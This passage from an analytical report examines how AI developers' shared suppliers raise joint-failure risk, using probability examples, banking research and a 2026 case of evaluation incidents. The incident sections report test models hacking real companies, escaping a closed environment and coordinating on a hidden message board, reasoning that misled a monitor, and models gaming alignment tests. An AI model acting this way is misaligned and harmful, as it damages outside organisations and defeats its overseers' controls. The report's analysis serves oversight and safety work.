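However, the loans are worth much more to Amazon as a way to obtain shares. They appear to be the convertible notes that Cape Fear Advisors examined, which their holder can exchange for Anthropic shares. On 30 September 2026, Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes, which Anthropic valued at $130.5 billion and Amazon valued at $146.2 billion. Amazon would give up a great deal if it set them off at face value. To use market value instead, the companies would first have to resolve the $15.7 billion difference between their valuations.

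D'Errico and Roukny say that compressing several kinds of contract together would require an explicit rule for exchanging one kind for another. For these loops, that would mean agreeing on how many shares equal a chip or an hour of computing. The share price changes constantly, and a developer that needs computers can't use shares of equal value in their place. Many of the investors' holdings are also unlike debts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Apart from voting and conversion, these shares have the same rights as the ones Anthropic is offering to the public, so they don't entitle a supplier to a fixed payment that could be set against a bill.

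Broadcom's loans to Anthropic replace cash payments with new debt, so they only resemble netting. Anthropic has agreed to a five-year lease of computing capacity worth $125.2 billion, and Broadcom will lend it up to $42 billion towards the cost, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Rijo explains that Anthropic can never draw the loan as cash. Instead of paying rent, it gives Broadcom a note, or promise to repay.

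Suppose $1 billion of rent is due and Anthropic pays with a note. Anthropic then owes Broadcom $1 billion plus 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly under the agreement. After a year it owes about $1.09 billion. The note postpones the payment and makes it larger, whereas compression would have cancelled the rent against a debt Broadcom owed Anthropic.

The loan may also be least useful to Anthropic after a default, when it most needs the money. Reuters found a warning in the prospectus that certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the loan to pay it. A netting agreement between banks, by contrast, is mainly useful after a default.

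These loops are still worth examining. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that big technology companies have about $3 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. A regulator with a full record of these commitments might find some payments to net, and would at least learn which companies would lose money together if a developer failed. But netting the payments would not reduce the number of suppliers that developers need. If Amazon and Anthropic settled their bills with a single payment each month, Anthropic would still rent the same computers from the same hosts.

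## How consolidation changes the chance of joint failure

Supplier contracts contain so little to compress that the theorems about compression can't establish whether developers would be safer with fewer suppliers. The theorems cover losses that spread through debts, whereas a shared supplier's failure affects all its customers directly, as the airline's collapse affected both banks. The risk then depends on how often the supplier fails and how many developers fail with it. The probabilities below are invented, and applying the arithmetic to AI suppliers is an inference, not a published result.

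### Four suppliers or one

Suppose four developers each have their own supplier, and each supplier has a 0.05 probability of failing in a given year. The failures are independent, meaning that one supplier's failure makes another's no more or less likely. Now suppose the four developers instead share one supplier that fails with probability 0.01, perhaps because their combined fees pay for better engineers and security.

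| Developers affected in a year | Probability with separate suppliers | Probability with one shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8145 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.1715 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0135 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.00000625 | 0.01 |
| Expected number | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Consolidation cuts the expected number of failures by four-fifths, from 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 with separate suppliers to 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 with the shared one. But it makes a joint failure 1,600 times more likely. The probability that all four separate suppliers fail is 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or about once in 160,000 years, while the shared supplier fails about once in 100 years.

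The fall in expected failures comes entirely from the assumption that the shared supplier is more reliable. If it also failed with probability 0.05, all four developers would fail together one year in twenty, so the expected number would still be 0.2 and sharing would change only whether the failures coincide.

The ratio of 1,600 depends just as heavily on independence. Four hosts might run the same software or draw power from the same grid. Let c be the probability of a common cause that stops all four suppliers, and q the probability that a supplier fails for reasons of its own. Then:

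Probability that all four fail = c + (1 − c) × q⁴

If a tenth of each supplier's failure probability comes from the common cause, c is 0.005. For each supplier's total to stay at 0.05, q must be about 0.045. The second term is then tiny, so the probability that all four fail is about 0.005. The expected number of failures is still 0.2.

| Share of failure probability due to the common cause | Probability that all four separate suppliers fail | Joint failure with the shared supplier, by comparison |
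|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00000625 | 1,600 times likelier |
| 1% | 0.0005 | 20 times likelier |
| 10% | 0.005 | Twice as likely |
| 20% | 0.01 | No likelier |

A common cause that accounts for 1% of failures removes most of the apparent advantage of separate suppliers. If it accounts for 20%, the advantage disappears, and the developers still have five times as many failures as they would with the shared supplier. Having four suppliers therefore helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. The table favours the shared supplier in one way, since it holds that supplier's probability of failure at 0.01 even though a cause that stops four hosts might well stop a fifth.

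### Outages, leaks and wrong answers

A supplier can fail by stopping its service, leaking a secret or delivering a wrong result. Engineers call these failures of availability, confidentiality and correctness, and adding a supplier affects each differently.

A backup host improves availability. If a developer can run its models at either of two independent hosts, it loses service only when both fail, so the probability of losing service falls from 0.05 to 0.0025. If a tenth of each host's failures come from a cause that affects both, the probability falls only to about 0.007. A developer that needs both hosts at once is more likely to lose service than one that relies on a single host, because a failure at either stops it.

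For confidentiality, adding suppliers increases the risk, because a secret is safe only if everyone who holds it keeps it safe. With two independent suppliers, the probability of a leak rises from 0.05 to 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, and with three it is about 0.143. This is the best argument for using fewer suppliers, but it applies to the number that hold each developer's secrets, not the number in the industry. Suppose four developers all give their unreleased models to the same three evaluators, and a break-in at any evaluator exposes all four models. Moving everyone to one of those evaluators would cut the probability that all four models leak from 0.143 to 0.05. If each developer instead used a different evaluator, its own risk would also be 0.05, but the probability of all four models leaking in the same year would be only 0.00000625, assuming independence.

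A second evaluation makes a correct result more likely if its errors are independent of the first's. If each of two independent evaluators has a 0.05 probability of missing a dangerous behaviour in a model, the probability that both miss it is 0.0025. If the second evaluator runs the same tests and has the same blind spots as the first, that probability stays at 0.05, and the developer has paid for a second evaluation that doesn't reduce it.

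Adding evaluators also produces more false alarms. If each of two evaluators wrongly reports a danger with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.0975. Using the majority view of three evaluators reduces the rates of both false alarms and missed dangers to about 0.007, but it also lets two evaluators who missed a danger outvote the one who found it. Where a missed danger is much worse than a delay, a developer would do better to investigate every alarm.

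These effects can conflict in a single decision. A backup host needs a copy of the model, so hiring one lowers the probability of an outage from 0.05 to 0.0025 but could raise the probability of a leak from 0.05 to 0.0975. Unlike an outage, a leak is permanent, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of the model.

### When a joint failure costs more than separate ones

Four failures at once often do more harm than four failures in different years. Customers can switch to another developer when one developer's service stops, but not when all four stop. If simultaneous failures did no extra harm, only the expected number of failures would matter, and the shared supplier would clearly be better.

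Suppose one failure does 1 unit of harm, two do 2 and three do 3, but all four together do C. The expected harm is about 0.2 with separate suppliers, because a joint failure is too rare to add much, and 0.01 × C with a shared one. The shared supplier is therefore the worse choice only if C is more than about 20, or five times the harm of four separate failures. If a tenth of the failures had a common cause, C would have to be more than about 36, because the separate suppliers would then fail together fairly often too.

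*Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) calls this extra danger "simultaneity risk" and includes a parameter for how much more simultaneous defaults cost than a sequence of single ones. It compares banks that all hold the same diversified assets with banks that hold different ones. Which is better depends partly on how often extreme losses occur, and the case for banks to hold different assets gets stronger as those losses become more common.

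Whether diversification helps also depends on who bears the losses. *Inefficient Diversification* argues that it can harm risk-averse depositors if it makes banks more likely to fail together, even though each bank fails less often. A company that used two AI models as backups for each other would be in a similar position, because losing both at once would hurt it far more than losing either one.

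For some harms, however, consolidation is safer. If a single stolen model gave attackers most of what they wanted, three more thefts would add little, and society should care mainly about the chance of at least one theft. That chance is about 0.185 with four separate suppliers and 0.01 with the shared one. But the shared supplier would be a more attractive target, so the chance of a theft there might be higher than 0.01.

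### Banks that diversify in the same way

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) examines a similar problem in banks' investments. In its model, diversification lowers each bank's probability of failure but makes a systemic crisis more likely. Full diversification is no longer desirable if a crisis costs more than the same banks failing separately.

*Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* (2021) models two banks that each hold one asset. The assets' returns are independent, and a bank fails if it earns less than it owes depositors. Suppose each return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each bank owes 0.2. Each bank then fails with probability 0.2, and both fail with probability 0.04. If each bank swaps half its asset for half of the other's, they earn the same amount and can only fail together, which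 happens with probability 0.08. The swap therefore makes each bank much less likely to fail but doubles the chance that both do. For example, if one asset returns 0.05 and the other 0.3, only one bank fails without the swap. With the swap, both earn 0.175 and both fail.

Spare capacity determines whether the same thing happens to developers. Suppose two developers each have their own host, so that each loses service with probability 0.05 and both do with probability 0.0025. If they split their work between the two hosts, and either host could take over everything, both probabilities become 0.0025, so each developer is safer and a joint outage is no more likely. But if there is no spare capacity and each developer needs both hosts, they go down together with probability 0.0975. Wagner's banks fall between these cases, because a good return on one asset can make up for only a limited loss on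 the other.

*Diversification and Systemic Risk* (Frey and Hledik, 2018) reports that Beale and colleagues reached a conclusion in 2011 similar to Wagner's, and objects that both works leave out contagion. Frey and Hledik simulated 1,000 random banking networks with 500 sets of asset returns for each. Diversification made the system more stable even though it made the banks' returns more alike, because fewer banks failed and could bring down their creditors. This objection probably carries less weight for AI suppliers, because a developer that loses its host does not normally default on debts to other developers, so preventing its failure does not prevent a cascade among them.

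*Diversification Can Control Probability of Default or Risk, but Not Both* raises a different objection. If each bank can bet against the other's asset instead of buying it, a joint default becomes less likely, but value at risk, a standard measure of how large losses could be, goes up. Developers can't do the equivalent, because it would mean renting a negative amount of computing.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) studies contagion. A dense network absorbs shocks smaller than the total spare cash in the system, but larger shocks cause it to fail. If four banks each have 5 left after paying their depositors and other senior creditors, the threshold is 20. When every bank owes every other the same amount, and those debts are large enough, a loss of 19 at one bank causes only that bank to default, because the others can absorb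 what it fails to pay. A loss of 21 causes all four to default. Fewer banks default after such a large loss if the system is divided into groups with only weak links between them, because the failing bank's senior creditors bear part of the loss.

Similarly, a big host might move customers between its data centres after a small outage, but an outage too large for its spare capacity would affect all its customers. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns debts. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that when losses pass through a network in simple proportion, a ring of firms is as stable as any other regular network. A shared supplier is closer to the counterexamples from Amini and Feinstein, in which one shock hits unequal banks at the same time.

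### Programs that fail together

Software research provides evidence on whether teams working separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

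Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on each program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times.

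Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer rounds its numbers. Working at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes either, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and so lead different people to make similar mistakes. They limit the result to this one application, and the programs were short and mostly written by people with little professional experience.

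*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, 48 produced a program good enough to include. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the errors in their experiment.

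Voting still cut failures by about two-thirds. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed at all. If the errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than one of the million tests at the same individual failure rates.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found something similar across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Voting among three or five programs gave a little over 40% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

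This suggests that two evaluators with different owners and staff might still overlook the same danger if they use similar tests or reason in similar ways. A developer looking for a second opinion would need to ask what the two have in common. Knight and Leveson make a related recommendation for software, noting that hardware designers look for failures their designs could share and change the designs to avoid them, rather than trusting chance to make the designs different.

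Nobody can confirm independence by waiting for joint failures either, if they are supposed to be very rare. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The figure of 0.00000625 a year has the same problem, because a century without a joint failure would be quite likely at that probability but also quite possible if the true probability were 0.005 a year.

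### When everyone chooses the most accurate supplier

Sharing a supplier can do harm even if nothing fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

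Suppose the candidates' true order of merit is A, B, C, but the algorithm ranks them A, C, B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. A firm with its own ranking would make more mistakes on average, but it might have avoided this one and hired B.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy under two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better on average when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. Then, however good the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever the other did, although together they would hire better people without it. This is not true of every more accurate algorithm, because a nearly perfect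 one would pick the best two candidates.

The loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest loss that self-interested choices can cause in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. It leaves other models of monoculture to later work.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI developers, because they don't compete for a limited supply of test results, but their incentives could resemble those of the two firms. In the example with four developers, each one that moves to the shared supplier cuts its own risk from 0.05 to 0.01. Much of the extra harm from a joint failure would fall on customers who have no alternative developer, and a developer choosing a supplier in its own interest has little reason to consider that harm.

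## Evaluation suppliers

Few organisations can test a frontier model before its release, and the best-known ones work for several developers. In 2026 a fault at one of them, the testing company Irregular, affected four developers. The case gives some evidence of what happens when developers share a supplier.

### Who tests whose models

The table lists outside evaluators and the developers that one side or a news outlet has named. It is certainly incomplete.

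| Evaluator | Type | Main subject | Developers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Company | Hacking ability | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Company | Resistance to hostile users | Not named |
| Accenture | Company | Not stated | Anthropic |
| METR | Non-profit | Loss of control, automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological risks | Anthropic |
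| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Hacking ability, among others | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| CAISI | Government | Security risks | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all worked with both METR and Irregular, and were the four participants in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users of its tests, and news reports about the 2026 fault add Meta and Google. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) mentions Gray Swan, which attacks leading models before release to find weaknesses, but does not name its clients.

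The seven evaluators specialise, so a developer may have only two or three outside organisations to choose from for any one kind of danger. If Irregular stopped work, for example, SecureBio could not take over its hacking tests, and METR would need time to build its own.

Few evaluators meet the requirements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in frontier models, including how tests can go wrong, and for independence, which rules out anyone who owns shares in the company. People with that expertise often already work for a developer.

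### The fault at Irregular

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and measures how well a model can break into them. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model must find a piece of information hidden on another machine. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking so they can see what the model could do without them.

The networks in these tests were connected to the internet, although they were not supposed to be and the prompts stated that they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company noticed, and some models then attacked real organisations.

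| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed first |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents |
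| 27 July | Anthropic informs Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular informs OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| By 7 August | Meta's incident is public |
| August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

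In Anthropic's most serious case, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude broke into the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database. In another case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. A third model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

OpenAI (2026) described a model that attacked a real website because the site's name matched that of the invented target, as in Anthropic's first case. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini got into three companies' servers but reportedly retrieved no information. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the breaches at the end of July and decided it did not have to tell the public.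 Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that by the time Google confirmed the breaches, it was one of the few big developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The three incidents involved six of these runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two rates are compatible, but neither confirms the other, because Anthropic's total may include tests that Irregular did not build and Irregular has not published its total.

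Even a rate this low matters, because Irregular usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At exactly 1 in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Across four such developers, the chance would be 86%. The same volume of testing should also give a shared evaluator more opportunities to notice a fault. Irregular says it missed this fault because the attacks usually came after hundreds of steps and because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity.

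Anthropic's first count was too low because the AI agents it used to choose which records to search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the records of those tests, including the January incident, in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of all kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

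Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, largely because the models had described the real systems as simulated in their written reasoning. By September it thought this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the Claude Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection was therefore not the whole cause, although Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without it.

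OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had a different cause. The test environment was closed, and OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown vulnerability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that several agents had coordinated the attack over multiple days on a message board they were not supposed to have. No outside evaluator had left a connection open, so we can learn little from the incident about sharing an evaluator. The incident matters to the Irregular case because it prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

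METR agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was for an initial eight weeks and could be extended. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Neither METR's report nor the white paper appears to be out as of early December 2026.

### One incident or several

Irregular maintains that the problem came from a single evaluation scenario and that the developers' disclosures do not describe materially separate incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Google became the fourth developer to disclose a breach, Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue. But in its July account, Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

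The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular's account gives no total and examines only the scenario with the matching company name, which explains one of Anthropic's three original incidents. In it, Irregular says it waited to publish until all relevant customers had commented publicly, but Google did not comment until the following month.

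Estimating how often a shared evaluator fails means counting causes, and the open connection may well have been a single cause. The damage depends instead on how many organisations the models broke into, which Irregular has not said.

The disagreement also affects how much Irregular had to fix. If the problem was one scenario with an unlucky name, retiring that scenario would fix it. Anthropic's account points to a wider problem in how Irregular's test environments connected to the internet. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for every model it tested, which fits Anthropic's account better.

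### Four developers and one repair

The case fits the definition of a common-cause failure. Four competitors trained their models separately, but all used Irregular, and the same kind of mistake exposed all four. The connection had been open in at least some tests since January, and for about six months neither Irregular nor any of its customers reported noticing it. Anthropic later admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

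The fault also led Irregular to pause the affected evaluations and Anthropic to pause all outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Anthropic had restarted these tests by 31 August. A developer that relied on Irregular alone and planned a release during the pause would have had to delay it or release the model without outside hacking tests.

On the other hand, sharing an evaluator spread the warning quickly once Anthropic began its search on 23 July. Six days later, OpenAI knew that its own models had been affected. If each developer had used a different evaluator, the others could have concluded nothing definite about their own tests from Anthropic's discovery. One company also repaired the fault for everyone, whereas four evaluators with the same weakness would each have had to fix it.

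The search took resources that few organisations have. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* expresses doubt that many other developers could have searched on that scale. A smaller developer that shares an evaluator with Anthropic benefits from the search without having to do it. But it can't count on this, because Anthropic searched only its own records, and Google's breaches became public only seven weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure.

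Developers could get much of the benefit without sharing an evaluator. OpenAI's published disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to look for problems at a different organisation, and evaluators could likewise warn one another about faults without merging. The harm depended more on sharing, because four separate evaluators would have had to make similar mistakes at about the same time to cause it. On balance, the case counts against moving more developers to one evaluator, although one case cannot show how often separate evaluators would have failed.

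In a second case that summer, a different shared evaluator, UK AISI, deliberately gave internet access to models it was testing from OpenAI and another developer. Some of the models acted outside the permitted area, and Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 was involved. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had more reason to watch the connection because it knew the connection existed. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that serving four large developers had made Irregular better at monitoring.

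AISI identified 19 such events in that evaluation, two of them involving OpenAI's model. In one of the two, the model reused a login credential that the other developer's model had left in a public place. The event was minor, but a problem did spread from one developer's model to another's because both were taking the same test. OpenAI's model would have been much less likely to find the credential if the tests had been separate.

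Most of the damage in the Irregular case fell on organisations outside the industry. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. The organisations that models attacked had not chosen Irregular, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion. A developer that weighs only its own losses would therefore spend too little on preventing such faults, whether or not it shares an evaluator.

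### When two evaluators miss the same danger

An evaluator can also fail by declaring a dangerous model safe.

Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the errors are correlated, the chance is higher:

Probability that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each evaluator's chance of missing the danger, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

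| Correlation | Both miss the danger | Second misses it if the first did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second evaluator cuts the chance of a miss by 8 percentage points, whereas an independent one would cut it by 16. A developer could get the same 8-point reduction by improving its first evaluator until it missed the danger 12% of the time.

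Consolidation also removes a chance of warning. If several developers' models share a dangerous tendency, separate evaluators might catch it in some of them and alert the rest of the industry.

### How different the evaluators are

No direct measurement of this correlation is available for the evaluators in the table, but several cases from 2025 and 2026 are relevant. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's own judgements, and the two have often agreed on the level of risk but disagreed about the argument for it.

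In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in Anthropic's argument weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from newer models had been low in July, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

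These disagreements show that METR does not simply repeat its client's conclusions, but it may still share Anthropic's errors because it often works from evidence that Anthropic has collected. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. If Anthropic's tests had missed a dangerous behaviour, the reviewers might have noticed a gap in the testing but could not have seen the behaviour itself.

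Irregular and Anthropic disagree more sharply about how much the choice of model mattered. Irregular does not think the incident with the matching company name reveals anything notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected website. Anthropic found large differences between models when it recreated parts of the incidents. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Irregular was commenting on a different incident from the one involving Mythos 5, so both companies could be right. But a developer that had only Irregular's account would have had less reason to retest its models.

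Anthropic also checked whether various safeguards would have stopped its three main incidents. One set of filters would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Two monitors that both relied on the model's reasoning could easily have made the same mistake, but that reasoning could not have misled a monitor that checked only network traffic.

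Organisations already share several tests and tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Irregular's evaluation suite and research conclusions. Irregular says it helped test Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and that several leading developers were using its platform a month later. Clauday's *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs* reports that Anthropic gave its audit software, Petri, to a new non-profit evaluator in May 2026. Petri uses one AI model to question another and a third to grade the answers. If outside evaluators also adopt Petri, they may miss whatever its scenarios leave out, just as Anthropic would.

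Shared tests let people compare models and repeat one another's work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the value of repeatable tests. A regulator comparing two models would want the same test for both, but a developer looking for unknown dangers would learn more from a variety of tests.

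Agreement between evaluators is also hard to interpret because the methods are still new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that a model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them in training. Two evaluators using such a test could therefore agree and both be wrong.

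### The cost of a second evaluator

A second round of testing costs money and takes staff time, and the developer may be in a hurry. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. Two evaluators could work at the same time, but the developer would have to prepare access for both and answer their questions.

Every additional evaluator also gives more people access to an unreleased model, often with its safeguards switched off. People usually worry that somebody will steal the model or leak a secret, but the model can also harm outsiders during a test. This happened in the Irregular case, although the model stayed with the developer and its evaluator. A second evaluator with equally poor controls would create another opportunity for such harm.

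The earlier example can be extended to compare this risk with the benefit of adding an evaluator. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the danger being tested for. With one evaluator, there is a 2% chance that the model has the danger and nobody finds it. An independent second evaluator reduces this to 0.4%, and one whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's reduces it to 1.2%. Suppose also that each additional evaluator brings a 1% chance of a serious leak or accident.

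| Second evaluator | Fall in undetected danger | Added chance of leak or accident | Worth adding if a leak or accident is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6 points | 1 point | Less than 1.6 times as harmful as a missed danger |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.8 points | 1 point | Less than 0.8 times as harmful |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out fees, delays and false alarms. They show why a second evaluator that uses the first one's methods can add more risk than it removes, even if it is competent. If a leak and a missed danger were equally harmful, only the independent evaluator would be worth adding.

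A developer can reduce the risk of an accident by giving the second evaluator records instead of a model, since someone who reads transcripts cannot accidentally let a model onto the internet. Anthropic found the January incident just by preparing records for METR, which shows that this approach can help. But the reviewer sees only the tests that someone else chose to run.

Anthropic is now trying an arrangement between these two. Six METR employees work in its offices, using its equipment and internal tools. They can investigate for themselves without the model having to run on another organisation's computers, but they also learn a great deal about a company that competes with METR's other partners.

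That makes it difficult for others to check their work. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most useful in such cases, but another evaluator could offer one only if Anthropic gave it similar access.

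Better security can lower the risk that each evaluator adds, though it may also push small evaluators out. Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow the same practices. By default, the test must run without internet access. The evaluator must confirm this beforehand, tell the model what it may not touch and monitor it throughout. A large company can spread the cost over many tests, while a small non-profit may give up such work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) goes further and proposes common access tiers for the whole field.

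Evaluators can follow the same security rules and still run different tests. Two evaluators can both keep their networks closed while one tests hacking ability on simulated companies and the other tests how a model behaves when its task is impossible. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a hacking test that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. It added one afterward.

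## Hosting suppliers

An AI developer can lose its service within minutes if its host stops operating, whereas losing an evaluator may force it to delay a release. Hosting is also AI developers' largest outside expense, and the two biggest buyers now use many of the same hosts.

### Who runs on whose computers

Google trains and runs its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres. Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also build their own, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the capacity they use. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a count by the investor newsletter AIStockWire, finds that more than half of the $1.57 trillion in signed contracts goes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. The count includes every contract at its full stated value, even when that value is only a maximum, so actual spending could be much lower.

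OpenAI ran everything on Microsoft's Azure from 2019 to 2023, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. In February 2025 it staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had run out of chips, and it later renegotiated its contract with Microsoft so that it could buy elsewhere. It has since signed deals with Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. In January 2026 it added 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the chip maker Cerebras (OpenAI, 2026). In November, *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported another 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave, over six years.

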